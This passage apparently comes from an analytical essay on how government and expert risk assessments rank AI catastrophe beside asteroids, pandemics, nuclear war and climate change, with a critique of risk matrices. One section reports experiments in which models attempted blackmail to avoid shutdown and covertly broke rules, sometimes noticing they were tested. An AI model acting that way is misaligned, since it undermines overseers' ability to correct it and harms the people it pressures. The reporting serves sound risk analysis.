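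The US assessment's advice also creates an order among the hazards, because it recommends plans where the evidence is adequate and research where it is not. This is a sensible way to begin, but over time it could direct money towards the best-studied hazards, whether or not they are the largest.

The researchers warn in a footnote that "Low confidence is not a proxy for low probability", but the AI chapter is less careful. A reader who learns that there is no compelling evidence for a takeover within 30 years will probably conclude that it is unlikely, even though the same statement would be true if nobody had looked for evidence.

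Some risks can be compared even when the estimates span a very wide range. At one impact every 10 million years, the chance of a devastating asteroid in the next 30 years is about 3 in a million. The assessment puts supereruptions at about one every 15,000 years, or 0.2% over the same period. If the chance of an AI catastrophe in that time were somewhere between 0.01% and 10%, it would be higher than the asteroid risk but could be higher or lower than the supereruption risk.

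| Hazard | Chance within 30 years | Compared with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Devastating asteroid | 0.0003% | Less likely than AI across the whole range |
| Supereruption | 0.2% | More or less likely, depending on the AI figure |
| AI catastrophe | 0.01% to 10% (assumed) | |

Anyone who accepts that range can conclude that an AI catastrophe is more likely than a large asteroid impact, despite a thousandfold uncertainty. They cannot say whether it is more likely than a supereruption, and not every supereruption would be a global catastrophe. A partial ranking like this would have given officials more information than no ranking, without requiring a best estimate for AI.

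### Evidence of misaligned behaviour

Experiments since the assessment have supplied some of the missing evidence. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the AI developer Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies in fictional workplaces. In one test, a model had access to company emails that showed an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options and reported no known cases of such behaviour in real use.

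Later in 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, measured how often models secretly broke rules or withheld information. Special training cut the rate in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. But the training also made models more likely to recognise they were being tested, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

These results show that models can act against their developers' intentions in ways that resemble the behaviour people worry about. They are much weaker evidence about the likelihood of catastrophe, which also requires a system powerful enough to do great harm and people who fail to stop it. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that a powerful system will develop harmful goals, a 10% chance that it could then cause a catastrophe, and a 10% chance that nobody would stop it. Their estimate of the chance of catastrophe is the product,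 0.2%. If the experiments convinced them that harmful goals were certain, that estimate would rise only to 1%. Someone who had started with a 1% chance of harmful goals would raise their estimate a hundredfold on the same evidence. The experiments should therefore matter most to people who doubted that misalignment would occur.

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), RAND researchers Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon considered three ways an AI system might kill everyone: nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. Lathrop and Moon had both worked on the 2024 assessment. The team could not show that AI would definitely be able to cause extinction by any of these routes, but could not rule it out either. Extinction would be difficult to cause because humans are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet. Even a pathogen that killed 99.99%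 of them would leave about 800,000 alive.

The team concluded that an AI system would need to aim at extinction, control key physical systems, deceive or persuade people, and survive without human maintenance. The first requirement is open to challenge. Rendall and colleagues are most concerned about a system that harms people only as a by-product, and such a system would not have to kill the last survivors deliberately if its activities made the planet uninhabitable. The team's three scenarios also cannot cover every route to extinction, a problem Kaplan and Garrick tried to solve with their "other" category.

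### Putting probabilities on AI scenarios

RAND's researchers used scenarios without attaching probabilities to them. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose using scenarios and assigning them probabilities. They argue that the main difficulty with AI arises before anyone estimates likelihood, because nobody can assign a probability to an event that nobody has imagined. Analysts also tend to assume that future disasters will resemble past ones.

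The proposal has three steps. One team writes detailed stories of possible AI catastrophes, including what might have prevented them. Insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate how often each kind of event would happen and how much damage it would do. Decision makers then combine the estimates. The teams repeat the process to identify more events that no one had previously imagined.

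The underlying mathematics comes from insurance. In its simplest form, the total loss over a period t is:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of catastrophes in the period and each Z is the loss from one of them. If events happen at a steady average rate and their size does not depend on how often they happen, the expected yearly loss is the rate multiplied by the average loss.

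Suppose underwriters consider two invented scenarios. An AI-driven power grid failure has a 1-in-500 chance each year and would cost $200 billion. A worldwide loss of control over AI systems has a 1-in-10,000 chance and would cost $50 trillion.

| Yearly chance of the worldwide scenario | Expected yearly loss from it | Expected yearly loss from both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $0.5 billion | $0.9 billion |
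| 1 in 10,000 | $5 billion | $5.4 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $50 billion | $50.4 billion |

The total depends almost entirely on the probability of the rarer event, which is also the one with the least evidence. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their method cannot remove this uncertainty, but they expect it to give better estimates than relying only on past events, which would put the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe at zero. They also think writing a scenario out in detail can calm exaggerated fears, because it exposes the implausible steps.

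The proposal's main precedent is a US programme that requires insurers to estimate losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks. In one exercise, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and the instructions specify the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind. Insurers estimate property damage, lost business and medical costs for workers, but they do not have to estimate how likely the attack is. The exercise shows that experts can put a figure on the damage from an event that has never happened, but it provides no precedent for estimating the likelihood of such an event, which is the harder half of the proposal.

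The damage also becomes harder to estimate as scenarios get worse. Insurers have data on what a power cut costs a business, and could use it to price a much longer one. They have no such data for human extinction or a permanent loss of control, where the size of the loss depends on how much people value future generations and human freedom.

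## The UK National Risk Register and the place of AI outside its matrix

Unlike the American researchers, the British government puts very different emergencies on a single grid of likelihood and impact. It publishes the grid in the National Risk Register, the public version of a classified government assessment. The latest edition, published on 14 July 2026, has 95 entries, made up of 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. They include floods, terrorist attacks and a nuclear strike abroad, but AI has no entry of its own.

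### From a scenario to a cell

A department or another public body is responsible for each risk, and it first describes a reasonable worst-case scenario, meaning the worst plausible version of the risk after setting aside highly unlikely extremes. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives the examples of a pandemic in which an unknown pathogen makes half the population ill, and a two-week river flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks.

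Officials then score the scenario for likelihood and impact, each on a five-band scale. The likelihood bands are below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%, so each boundary is five times the one before. The impact bands run from minor to catastrophic, and the score covers seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment.

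The government says that the most severe consequences across those seven dimensions drive the impact score. This resembles the "highest" rule that Konisky applied to air pollution, and it could distort the results in a similar way. If the score depends on the worst dimension alone, a disaster that is catastrophic only for the economy scores the same as one that is catastrophic in all seven.

Panels of experts from industry, local bodies, charities and universities review the assessments, alongside government specialists. For the 2023 edition, the Cabinet Office, which runs the register, drew on hundreds of experts and 25,000 pieces of data. The choice of scenario matters a great deal, and outside reviewers can challenge a bad choice or an implausible figure.

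Suppose a hazard has a 10% chance of killing at least 100 people over the next five years, a 0.8% chance of killing at least 1,000, and a 0.1% chance of killing at least 10,000. A department could reasonably call any of these the worst plausible version. Depending on which it chose, the hazard would fall in the second-highest, second-lowest or lowest likelihood band. The register records only one point on the curve of likelihood against deaths, which Kaplan and Garrick would have drawn in full.

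### Pandemics, nuclear war and floods

These are the positions of some of the main entries.

| Entry | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Future pandemic | Catastrophic | 5–25% |
| Loss of drinking water | Catastrophic | 5–25% |
| National power outage | Catastrophic | Low |
| Nuclear miscalculation abroad | Significant | 1–5% |
| Coastal, river and surface water flooding | Significant | 1–5% |
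| Heatwave | Significant | 1–5% |
| Cyber attack | Moderate | 5–25% |
| Climate change | No cell | No cell |
| AI | No cell | No cell |

A pandemic and the loss of drinking water are the most likely catastrophic risks in the register. The government raised the impact score for water in this edition because further analysis showed that a failure would disrupt essential services far more than it had expected.

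The nuclear entry covers only a "miscalculation" that does not involve the UK or its allies. In the 2023 edition, the Cabinet Office's *Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK* describes this as one state launching a nuclear strike because it wrongly believes another is about to attack. On the 2026 grid, this risk is in the same cell as floods and heatwaves.

The position makes sense only because the register measures harm to the UK and its interests. A nuclear exchange between two distant countries could kill millions of people and still do less damage in Britain than a widespread loss of drinking water. A British emergency planner can reasonably put water first, but that order is not a ranking of global risks. The entry also leaves out any nuclear war in which Britain takes part, and the government says it does not publish or individually list some highly sensitive subjects.

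The pandemic entry describes a much smaller event than the forecasting tournament did. If the chance stayed between 5% and 25% in every five-year period, the probability of at least one such pandemic by 2100 would be 54% to 99%. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that a natural pathogen would kill a tenth of humanity by then.

### AI as a chronic risk

AI is missing from the grid because the government classes it as a chronic risk, a lasting challenge that does gradual damage. The grid covers only acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response. Professional Security's *UK risk register digest* reports that the government removed chronic risks from the register in 2023, saying they needed a separate process.

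That process produced the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* in July 2025, which covers 26 risks, including AI and climate change. The government considered "traditional, probabilistic impact assessments less effective" for long-lasting risks that affect many systems at once. Its analysts instead reviewed the evidence on each risk, held workshops on how it might develop, and mapped its effects on other risks. They gave no likelihood bands or impact scores.

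A likelihood band suits climate change poorly, because it makes no sense to ask whether something already under way will occur within five years. But analysts can estimate the chance of a particular outcome by a particular date, as the American researchers did for warming above 2°C. They could do the same for AI, for example by estimating the chance that developers lose control of an advanced system before 2031.

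The chapter on AI focuses on the most capable general-purpose models. It covers biased decisions, disinformation, fraud, cyber attacks, job losses, energy use and the growing power of a few technology companies. The longer-term risks it covers include an arms race between countries that makes agreement on misuse harder to reach. It mentions that progress may outpace safety measures but does not discuss misalignment or loss of control.

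The chapter on climate change has much firmer numbers. The world has warmed by about 1.3°C since pre-industrial times, sea levels have risen by about 21 centimetres since 1900, and 5.5 million British homes and businesses are at risk of flooding. The chapter predicts more deaths from heat, more droughts and possible food shortages if global supply chains fail. Like the AI chapter, it covers damage to British life and does not consider human extinction.

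The analysis does rank risks in one way, by counting the connections between them. Challenges to international institutions directly affect the most other risks and vulnerabilities. Hostile activity by foreign states has the most connections overall, with terrorism, cyber security and climate change tied for second. AI does not come first on either count. However, each connection counts equally, so helping someone design a biological weapon adds no more to AI's total than helping someone commit fraud. The count can show officials where one policy might reduce several risks, but it is a poor measure of how much harm each risk could do.

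Chronic risks can still influence the matrix. Whenever officials update the register, the department responsible for each acute risk must show how chronic risks affect that risk. Much of the harm from climate change in Britain therefore appears under floods and heatwaves. The analysts' diagram for AI has seven example connections, only two of which lead to acute risks: cyber attacks, and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

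AI has already affected which risks the register includes. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) announced seven new entries, including cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems. It presented these attacks in the context of a rapid increase in the sophistication and spread of AI. But an existing risk can easily change in size without moving on the register's grid. If AI raised the chance of a major cyber attack from 6% to 24%, the attack would be four times as likely but stay in the 5–25% band.

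### Loss of control in a separate register

In February 2026 the Cabinet Office was asked in a parliamentary question whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. In his reply, *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister Dan Jarvis (2026) did not promise to add them, but pointed to a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. That register covers risks to national security, defence, the economy and society, and includes loss-of-control scenarios.

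His answer shows that AI's absence from the grid does not mean officials have dismissed the danger. But he gave no likelihood or impact for the scenarios, so nobody can use his answer to compare them with a pandemic.

A second question that month asked how the government coordinates its preparations for such scenarios. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) replied that many experts take the possibility seriously. He described the government's AI Security Institute's research into whether models can evade human control and their tendency to act against their developers' aims, and a fund of up to £27 million for alignment research. The research may make an incident less likely, but Narayan did not say who would coordinate the response to one.

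By October the government was treating loss of control more like an emergency. *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026) defined the risk as autonomous AI systems evading human oversight. The government announced work on how to respond to serious incidents involving AI agents, and said it would consider how organisations should report near misses. A sudden incident of this kind fits the definition of an acute risk better than a chronic one. The chronic label suits job losses and bias, which build up over years, but a single label for AI has to cover both kinds of risk.

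*Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in July that more than 125 British lawmakers wanted the government to give superintelligent AI that status. By December the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was warning that AI could soon operate without human control (Woollacott, 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). This political concern isn't evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, but it makes the lack of a published estimate harder to defend.

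### Different periods on the same scale

Even for the risks that do have a cell, the likelihood scale has two meanings. Officials estimate the chance of a malicious act, such as a cyber attack, over the next two years, but they estimate the chance of other events over five. If P is the probability over a period of T years, and the risk is the same each year, the yearly chance is:

1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

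The boundaries between the bands therefore correspond to different yearly chances.

| Boundary on the grid | Yearly chance of a malicious act | Yearly chance of another event |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 1% |
| 25% | 13% | 5.6% |

The register assesses malicious risks over two years and other risks over five, so a malicious act has to be about two and a half times as likely in a given year to reach the same band. A flood can therefore land in a higher band than a terrorist attack that is more likely in any one year. An attack with a 2% yearly chance has about a 4% chance over two years, which puts it in the 1–5% band. A flood with a 1.5% yearly chance has about a 7% chance over five years, which puts it in the 5–25% band.

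The UK government uses the shorter period for malicious threats because they can change much more quickly. This is a good reason not to forecast an attack five years ahead, but officials could still have converted both figures to a yearly chance before plotting them.

The nuclear entry is especially hard to interpret because a state would launch the strike deliberately but on a mistaken belief, and the guide does not specify whether the two-year or five-year period applies. A 1–5% chance is about 0.2% to 1% a year over five years, or about 0.5% to 2.5% a year over two. Hellman's estimate of 1% a year for nuclear war is at the top of the first range and inside the second, but it was not limited to wars that exclude Britain and its allies.

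AI misalignment would raise a similar question if it were ever added to the matrix. It would probably count as non-malicious, but the government's reason for using two years applies to AI at least as well as to terrorism. Either period would also exclude a danger expected ten years from now. Regular updates would eventually bring that danger within the assessment period, though perhaps too late for measures that take a decade to prepare.

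### How a matrix can misorder risks

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2008), is the best-known critique of such grids. Cox took the true size of a risk to be its expected loss, and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks. Many very different risks share a cell, and sometimes the smaller of two risks gets the higher rating.

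The errors are worst when more severe events tend to be less likely. A simple matrix might measure probability and severity from 0 to 1 and divide each scale at 0.5. It would rate a risk high if both values are above 0.5, medium if only one is, and low if neither is.

| Risk | Probability | Severity | Rating | Probability × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |
| B | 0.375 | 0.375 | Low | 0.141 |
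| C | 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |

B has more than twice the expected loss of A or C, yet it gets the lowest rating. The probability and severity of each risk add up to 0.75, and the same error occurs for every pair of medium and low risks that follow this pattern. Tossing a coin would order such a pair correctly half the time, which is better than using the matrix, which is always wrong. Cox therefore called matrices "worse than useless" in such cases, which are quite common in practice (the blog Eight to Late, 2009).

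Cox also required, as a minimum, that every risk in a matrix's top category be larger than every risk in its bottom one. This means the two categories can't share a border. Expected loss rises along such a border, so a risk just inside the bottom category at one end would be larger than a risk just inside the top category at the other. A matrix therefore needs a middle category to keep the extremes apart, and it can't be trusted to order risks that are close together.

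The British grid does not closely match Cox's worst case. Of the 20 labels in its row for significant impact, 16 are in likelihood bands of 1% or more, so severe risks are not consistently rare. The government also lists its most significant risks without numbering them, which avoids claiming an exact order. But catastrophes on the scale that Ord and the forecasters studied are much rarer than ordinary emergencies, and adding them to the grid would bring it closer to Cox's worst case.

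Researchers disagree about how to respond to these faults. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems and recommends replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods. Talbot points out that many people read Cox's article as a condemnation of matrices, although Cox concluded only that they "should be used with caution" and with careful explanations of the judgments behind them.

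Krisper's advice is sound for floods, which have long records. It is harder to follow for AI, where a precise probability would suggest knowledge that nobody has. Using a broad band instead would still require someone to choose the band. If the evidence allowed any probability from 0.01% to 10%, AI could belong in four of the five bands. The online version of the 2023 register added error bars to individual entries. Similar bars on the grid could show this uncertainty, and would make it obvious that AI's position was close to a guess.

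### No upper limit on impact

The top impact band is a more serious problem for comparing threats to humanity. According to IT Pro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security*, the 2023 edition defined a catastrophic impact as more than 1,000 deaths or losses of tens of billions of pounds, with no upper limit. The 2026 guide describes the band more loosely, as large numbers of casualties and high economic costs.

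Under the 2023 threshold, these invented events would all get the same impact score. The pandemic makes half of Britain's 69 million people ill and kills 1% of those who fall ill.

| Event | Deaths in the UK | Impact score |
|---|---|---|
| Prolonged national power outage | 1,100 | 5 |
| Severe pandemic | 345,000 | 5 |
| Human extinction | 69 million | 5 |

The missing limit can reverse the order of two risks even if everyone agrees on the numbers. If the power outage had a 5.1% chance over five years and the pandemic a 4.9% chance, the two would have the same impact score but the outage would be in a higher likelihood band, so it would rank higher on the grid. Yet its expected loss would be about 56 deaths, compared with about 17,000 for the pandemic.

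The government could reduce this problem by adding more impact bands, for example at 10,000, 100,000, 1 million and 10 million deaths. But extinction might never appear on the matrix, because a reasonable worst-case scenario leaves out highly unlikely extremes. The guide does not specify how unlikely an extreme must be for officials to exclude it.

For the largest threats, the excluded extreme scenarios can account for most of the expected loss. A 0.1% chance of extinction over five years would mean 69,000 expected deaths in Britain alone, while a 15% chance of the hypothetical pandemic would mean about 52,000. Officials could reasonably exclude extinction as too unlikely and put the pandemic near the top of the matrix, even though extinction has the higher expected loss.

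### What emergency planners need

The Cabinet Office describes the register as a planning tool for professionals and not a prediction of future events. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which draws on a review of the register's method, explains that departments and local organisations use the scenarios to write response plans and build the capacity to carry them out. The government did not build the register to compare threats to humanity.

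For planning, one concrete scenario is often more useful than a full probability curve. A hospital manager can use the pandemic scenario to plan for staff absences, or the power outage scenario to check whether the backup generators work. England's 38 Local Resilience Forums, which bring together emergency services, councils and health providers, adapt the national list of risks to their areas. Lincolnshire's plans cover surges from the North Sea, for example, and Derbyshire's cover reservoirs and wildfires.

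The top band's lack of an upper limit also matters less to these planners. A disaster in that band already calls for a full national response, and no emergency plan would help after human extinction. The lack of a limit matters much more to someone deciding how much to spend on prevention, because preventing extinction would be worth far more than preventing a power outage.

The UK government also prepares for consequences that many risks share. A hospital needs the same generators whether a storm, a hostile state or an AI system has cut off its electricity. Some existing plans would therefore help in an AI emergency, and this overlap is a strong argument against demanding a separate cell in the matrix for every possible cause.

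Those plans might not be enough if the AI system were still active. Unlike a storm, an AI agent that had escaped human control might interfere with the engineers repairing the power lines or attack another system. The Cabinet Office acknowledged in October 2026 that a major incident involving AI agents could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments usually prepare for, and that responding to one would require new expertise and capabilities.

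## Two expert surveys and the boundaries of the AI category

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, an annual ranking of 33 worldwide dangers, includes a separate entry for AI. The Forum surveyed its network of business leaders, academics, officials and campaigners in August and September 2025. It used 1,302 of the responses, and 1,105 people rated the severity of at least one risk. About 38% of respondents came from business and 24% from academia, and more than half lived in Europe or North America. Respondents did not have to specialize in the hazards they rated, so a banker could rate infectious diseases.

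The main question read "Please estimate the likely impact (severity) of the following risks". Respondents gave each risk a score from 1 to 7 for the next two years and another for the next ten. The Forum ranked the risks by their average scores.

| Risk | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather events | 4 | 1 |
| Critical change to Earth systems | 24 | 3 |
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 30 | 5 |
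| State-based armed conflict | 5 | 12 |
| Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards | 28 | 20 |
| Infectious diseases | 27 | 22 |

AI ranked 25 places higher over the ten-year period than over the two-year period, the largest rise of any risk. It ranked below infectious diseases, weapons and armed conflict over two years, but above all three over ten. Extreme weather ranked above AI in both periods.

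### What a severity score can mean

"Likely impact" could mean how bad an event would be if it happened, or how much harm to expect after allowing for the chance that it never happens. A respondent might give nuclear war a 7 under the first meaning and a 2 under the second. The Forum's definition of severity refers to effects on people, the economy and the environment, but does not mention probability. The low ranks for weapons suggest that many respondents did allow for probability, since few things on the list could do more damage than a nuclear war.

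The scores also have no unit. Averaging them means treating the step from 6 to 7 as equal to the step from 1 to 2. The average also hides disagreement, since a risk that everyone scores 4 has the same average as one that half the respondents score 1 and the other half score 7. A score of 7 covers everything from a global depression to human extinction, much like the top impact band in the British register.

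Ranking risks by their average scores can exaggerate small differences. Biodiversity loss had the largest increase in average score between the two periods, but AI rose one more place in the ranking than biodiversity loss did. All the averages were between about 2.5 and 6, so a modest change in score can move a risk past many others.

AI ranked higher when the Forum asked which single risk was most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, coming eighth with 4% of the votes. This is compatible with ranking 30th for severity over two years, because a few very worried respondents can raise a risk's rank in a count of first choices without changing its average severity score much.

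The survey is good evidence of what influential people worry about, and it may help predict which problems will get attention. It is much weaker evidence that AI will do more harm than disease over the next decade, because the respondents did not estimate deaths, costs or probabilities.

### Dividing AI into 24 risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked for probabilities, but only for risks from AI. Their panel of 272 experts from 37 countries judged 24 such risks, including misalignment, fraud, job losses and environmental damage. The researchers used the Delphi technique of repeated anonymous surveys, which Beard and his co-authors had recommended for AI.

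The study had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all of them. The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely each level was over the next five years.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
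| Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate or severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more |

The full scale covered eight more kinds of harm, including damage to infrastructure, democracy and privacy. A total surveillance state, for example, counted as catastrophic even if nobody died. MIT FutureTech, one of the research groups behind the study, told experts to use the highest level that any kind of harm reached.

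The business-as-usual scenario assumed that organisations and governments would continue their existing practices without adding protections specific to AI. A second scenario assumed "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. These were the average probabilities of catastrophic harm by 2030:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
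| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |

The entry for weapons and cyberattacks covers people using AI to develop or use weapons, including biological and nuclear ones. Its 95% confidence interval under business as usual runs from 15.1% to 27.5% and includes the figure for misalignment, so it is uncertain which of the two ranks higher.

Misalignment's rank also depends on how one summarises the answers. It ranks higher when only the worst outcomes count, because averaging across all five severity levels raises the rank of risks that are likely to do moderate harm. False information was among the five worst risks by average severity and misalignment was not, yet experts gave false information only a 12.8% chance of causing a catastrophe.

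The 17% warrants caution, partly because it is a mean, which a few very high answers can raise, whereas the forecasting tournament reported medians. The experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes, and they disagreed more about misalignment than about most other risks. Some panellists doubted that current AI systems have goals of their own. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey, and who rate only their own specialism, may be unusually worried about it.

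### A million deaths and a tenth of humanity

These figures are not comparable with the forecasting tournament's, even though both use the word "catastrophic", because the tournament's threshold of 10% of humanity is 800 times as high as one million deaths, which is about 0.01%. The next table shows how each study would classify an AI disaster as large as some familiar events.

| Size of the AI disaster | Deaths as a share of 8 billion people | Catastrophic in the Delphi study | Catastrophe in the tournament |
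|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Katrina: over $100 billion in damage, fewer than 2,000 deaths | Under 0.0001% | Yes | No |
| Covid-19: about 7 million recorded deaths | 0.09% | Yes | No |
| The 1918 influenza: at least 50 million deaths | 0.6% | Yes | No |
| Invented event: 900 million deaths within five years | 11% | Yes | Yes |

The financial threshold is especially easy to reach. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some risks were already causing more damage than that every year.

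The AI experts in the tournament gave AI a 0.35% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, about a fiftieth of the Delphi panel's figure for misalignment alone. One person could hold both views if they believed that at most one in 50 misalignment disasters that reached the Delphi threshold would kill a tenth of humanity.

Converting one study's figures into the other's requires knowing how likely disasters of each size are. The Delphi answers do not contain that information, because every outcome above the threshold falls in the same level. They also do not show how much of the 17% involves deaths and how much involves money, democracy or privacy.

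### One pandemic, several entries

The boundary between AI and other hazards is also unclear in both surveys. The World Economic Forum says AI may have placed low in its two-year ranking because respondents consider its dangers distant, or because they see them as part of other risks, such as armed conflict or misinformation, which ranked second. If the second explanation is right, AI's low rank would partly reflect how the Forum divided risks into categories.

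The Forum's definitions overlap. Its AI entry covers any negative consequence of advances in AI for individuals, businesses, ecosystems or economies. A pandemic that terrorists start with an AI-designed virus fits that entry, but it also fits the entry for infectious diseases, which covers man-made pathogens, and the one for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It could also count under frontier technologies, which include biotechnology. Respondents who consider such a pandemic the gravest danger of the decade could raise their score for any or all of the four entries.

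The Delphi study's AI risk categories also overlap. Saeri and colleagues describe their list as designed to be mutually exclusive, but acknowledge in a footnote that an AI system helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". The "dangerous capabilities" entry also covers harm from misaligned systems, so it overlaps with misalignment.

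These overlaps make the study's headline result easy to misread. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If each had exactly a 10% chance and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be:

1 − 0.9^18 = 85%

If the 18 entries were different labels for the same event, the combined probability would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for a combined probability, and they warn against inferring a high one from the separate figures.

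Overlap can also reverse the order of AI and pandemics. Suppose that over some period there is a 3% chance of an AI catastrophe without a pandemic, a 4% chance of a catastrophic pandemic not involving AI, and a 2% chance of a catastrophic pandemic that someone starts with AI help. Suppose also that at most one of these happens, so the chance of any catastrophe is 9%.

| Where AI-assisted pandemics count | AI | Pandemics | Ranks first | Sum of the two |
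|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under AI only | 5% | 4% | AI | 9% |
| Under pandemics only | 3% | 6% | Pandemics | 9% |
| Under both | 5% | 6% | Pandemics | 11% |

The danger is the same in every row, but AI ranks first in one and pandemics in the other two. Counting the shared cases twice also makes the total two percentage points too high. The choice of category can reverse the order whenever the overlap (here 2%) is larger than the difference between the parts that do not overlap (here 1%).

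Redrawing the boundary between AI and pandemics could reverse the order of Ord's figures for AI (10%) and engineered pandemics (about 3.3%) only if at least a third of his AI risk came from pathogens, because more than 3.3 percentage points would have to move from AI to pandemics. The Delphi figures for misalignment and weapons are much closer together, and moving about two percentage points from weapons to misalignment would make them equal.

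### Cause, mechanism or multiplier

One way to avoid double counting is to assign each catastrophe to its first cause. The AI-assisted pandemic would then count under AI. This method is useful to a government deciding whether to restrict access to powerful models, because it shows how much harm might begin with them. But the terrorists' decision to attack came before the AI's involvement, so someone still has to choose which cause counts as first.

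Counting by first cause also hides how much difference AI made. Suppose half of the AI-assisted attackers in the example would have succeeded without it. AI would then be responsible for only one of the two percentage points, and assigning the other to pandemics would put them first again, at 5% to AI's 4%. The rule also becomes less informative as AI spreads, because almost every attack may eventually involve AI somewhere, as some forecasters on the 2026 expert panel already expected.

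The alternative is to count a catastrophe by its final mechanism, meaning whatever kills people. The pandemic would count under pandemics whether a bat, a terrorist or an AI system started it. A health ministry could reasonably prefer this rule, because hospitals and vaccine factories have to prepare for the disease however it starts.

For misalignment, however, this rule could hide almost the entire risk. A misaligned system that killed everyone with engineered pathogens or nuclear weapons would add nothing to the figure for AI. The ranking could show AI as nearly harmless even if AI had raised the other figures.

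A third option treats AI as a multiplier of other risks instead of giving it its own entry, much as Willis and colleagues did for nuclear war. In the example, AI-assisted attacks raise the chance of a catastrophic pandemic from 4% to 6%, so the multiplier is 1.5 if none of those attacks would have succeeded without AI. This approach shows officials which existing dangers AI makes worse and also lets them include its benefits. If AI also helped scientists develop vaccines that cut the risk by one percentage point, the net increase would be from 4% to 5%.

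But that net figure combines a two-point increase and a one-point reduction, which call for different policies. The method also requires an estimate of the risk in a world without AI, which nobody can observe. And it cannot represent a harm that only AI could cause. If people permanently lost control of their future to AI systems without a war or a pandemic, the risk of that outcome without AI would be zero, and would stay zero whatever it was multiplied by.

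The most practical solution is to publish the overlap separately. A table that listed 3% for AI alone, 4% for pandemics alone and 2% for both together would let readers apply whichever rule suited their purpose. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) shows how analysts could record the necessary detail. For a biological attack, Chin treats a model with dangerous capabilities as the hazard, the release of the pathogen as the event, and mass injury and death as the consequence. Chin also distinguishes misuse from misalignment by separating harm that people cause from harm that AI systems cause.

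Recording overlaps takes more work as the list of hazards grows, because four hazards have six possible pairs and ten have 45. Forecasters would also have to estimate each overlap, which may be harder than estimating the total. But an analyst needs this detail only where an overlap is large enough to change the ranking.

Chin lists six catastrophic AI risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical risk. These include parts of nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, so ranking AI beside them as if all four were separate would be misleading.

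### A list with only military AI

The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) defines the AI category much more narrowly, covering only AI in military decision-making. Its other four risks are climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction, and asteroids. The report describes each risk and how governments manage it, but doesn't score them on a common scale.

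The AI entry is mainly about systems that analyse intelligence and recommend actions to commanders. Denise Garcia, the political scientist who wrote its main article, warns that these systems can fail in situations unlike their training data, and that opponents can manipulate them. They also work so fast that leaders in a crisis may feel they have to act before they understand what is happening. Garcia considers the use of AI in nuclear command the most serious danger.

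That danger overlaps almost completely with the entry for weapons of mass destruction. A nuclear war that began with an AI system's false alarm would count under AI if classified by its initial cause, but under weapons if classified by what did the damage. In the weapons entry, Wilfred Wan of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute also discusses AI in nuclear command. He considers it important, but arguably less worrying than the growing tendency of military operations to mix nuclear and conventional forces and to extend into space and computer networks.

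The foundation's focus on military AI makes sense for an organisation that wants governments to agree on rules, because armies already use these systems and diplomats are negotiating over them. But a false alarm is usually a malfunction rather than a system pursuing goals that nobody intended. The list has no place for misalignment outside the military, such as a commercial system that escapes its developers' control. It has no place for natural pandemics either, though an AI-designed virus could count under biological weapons.

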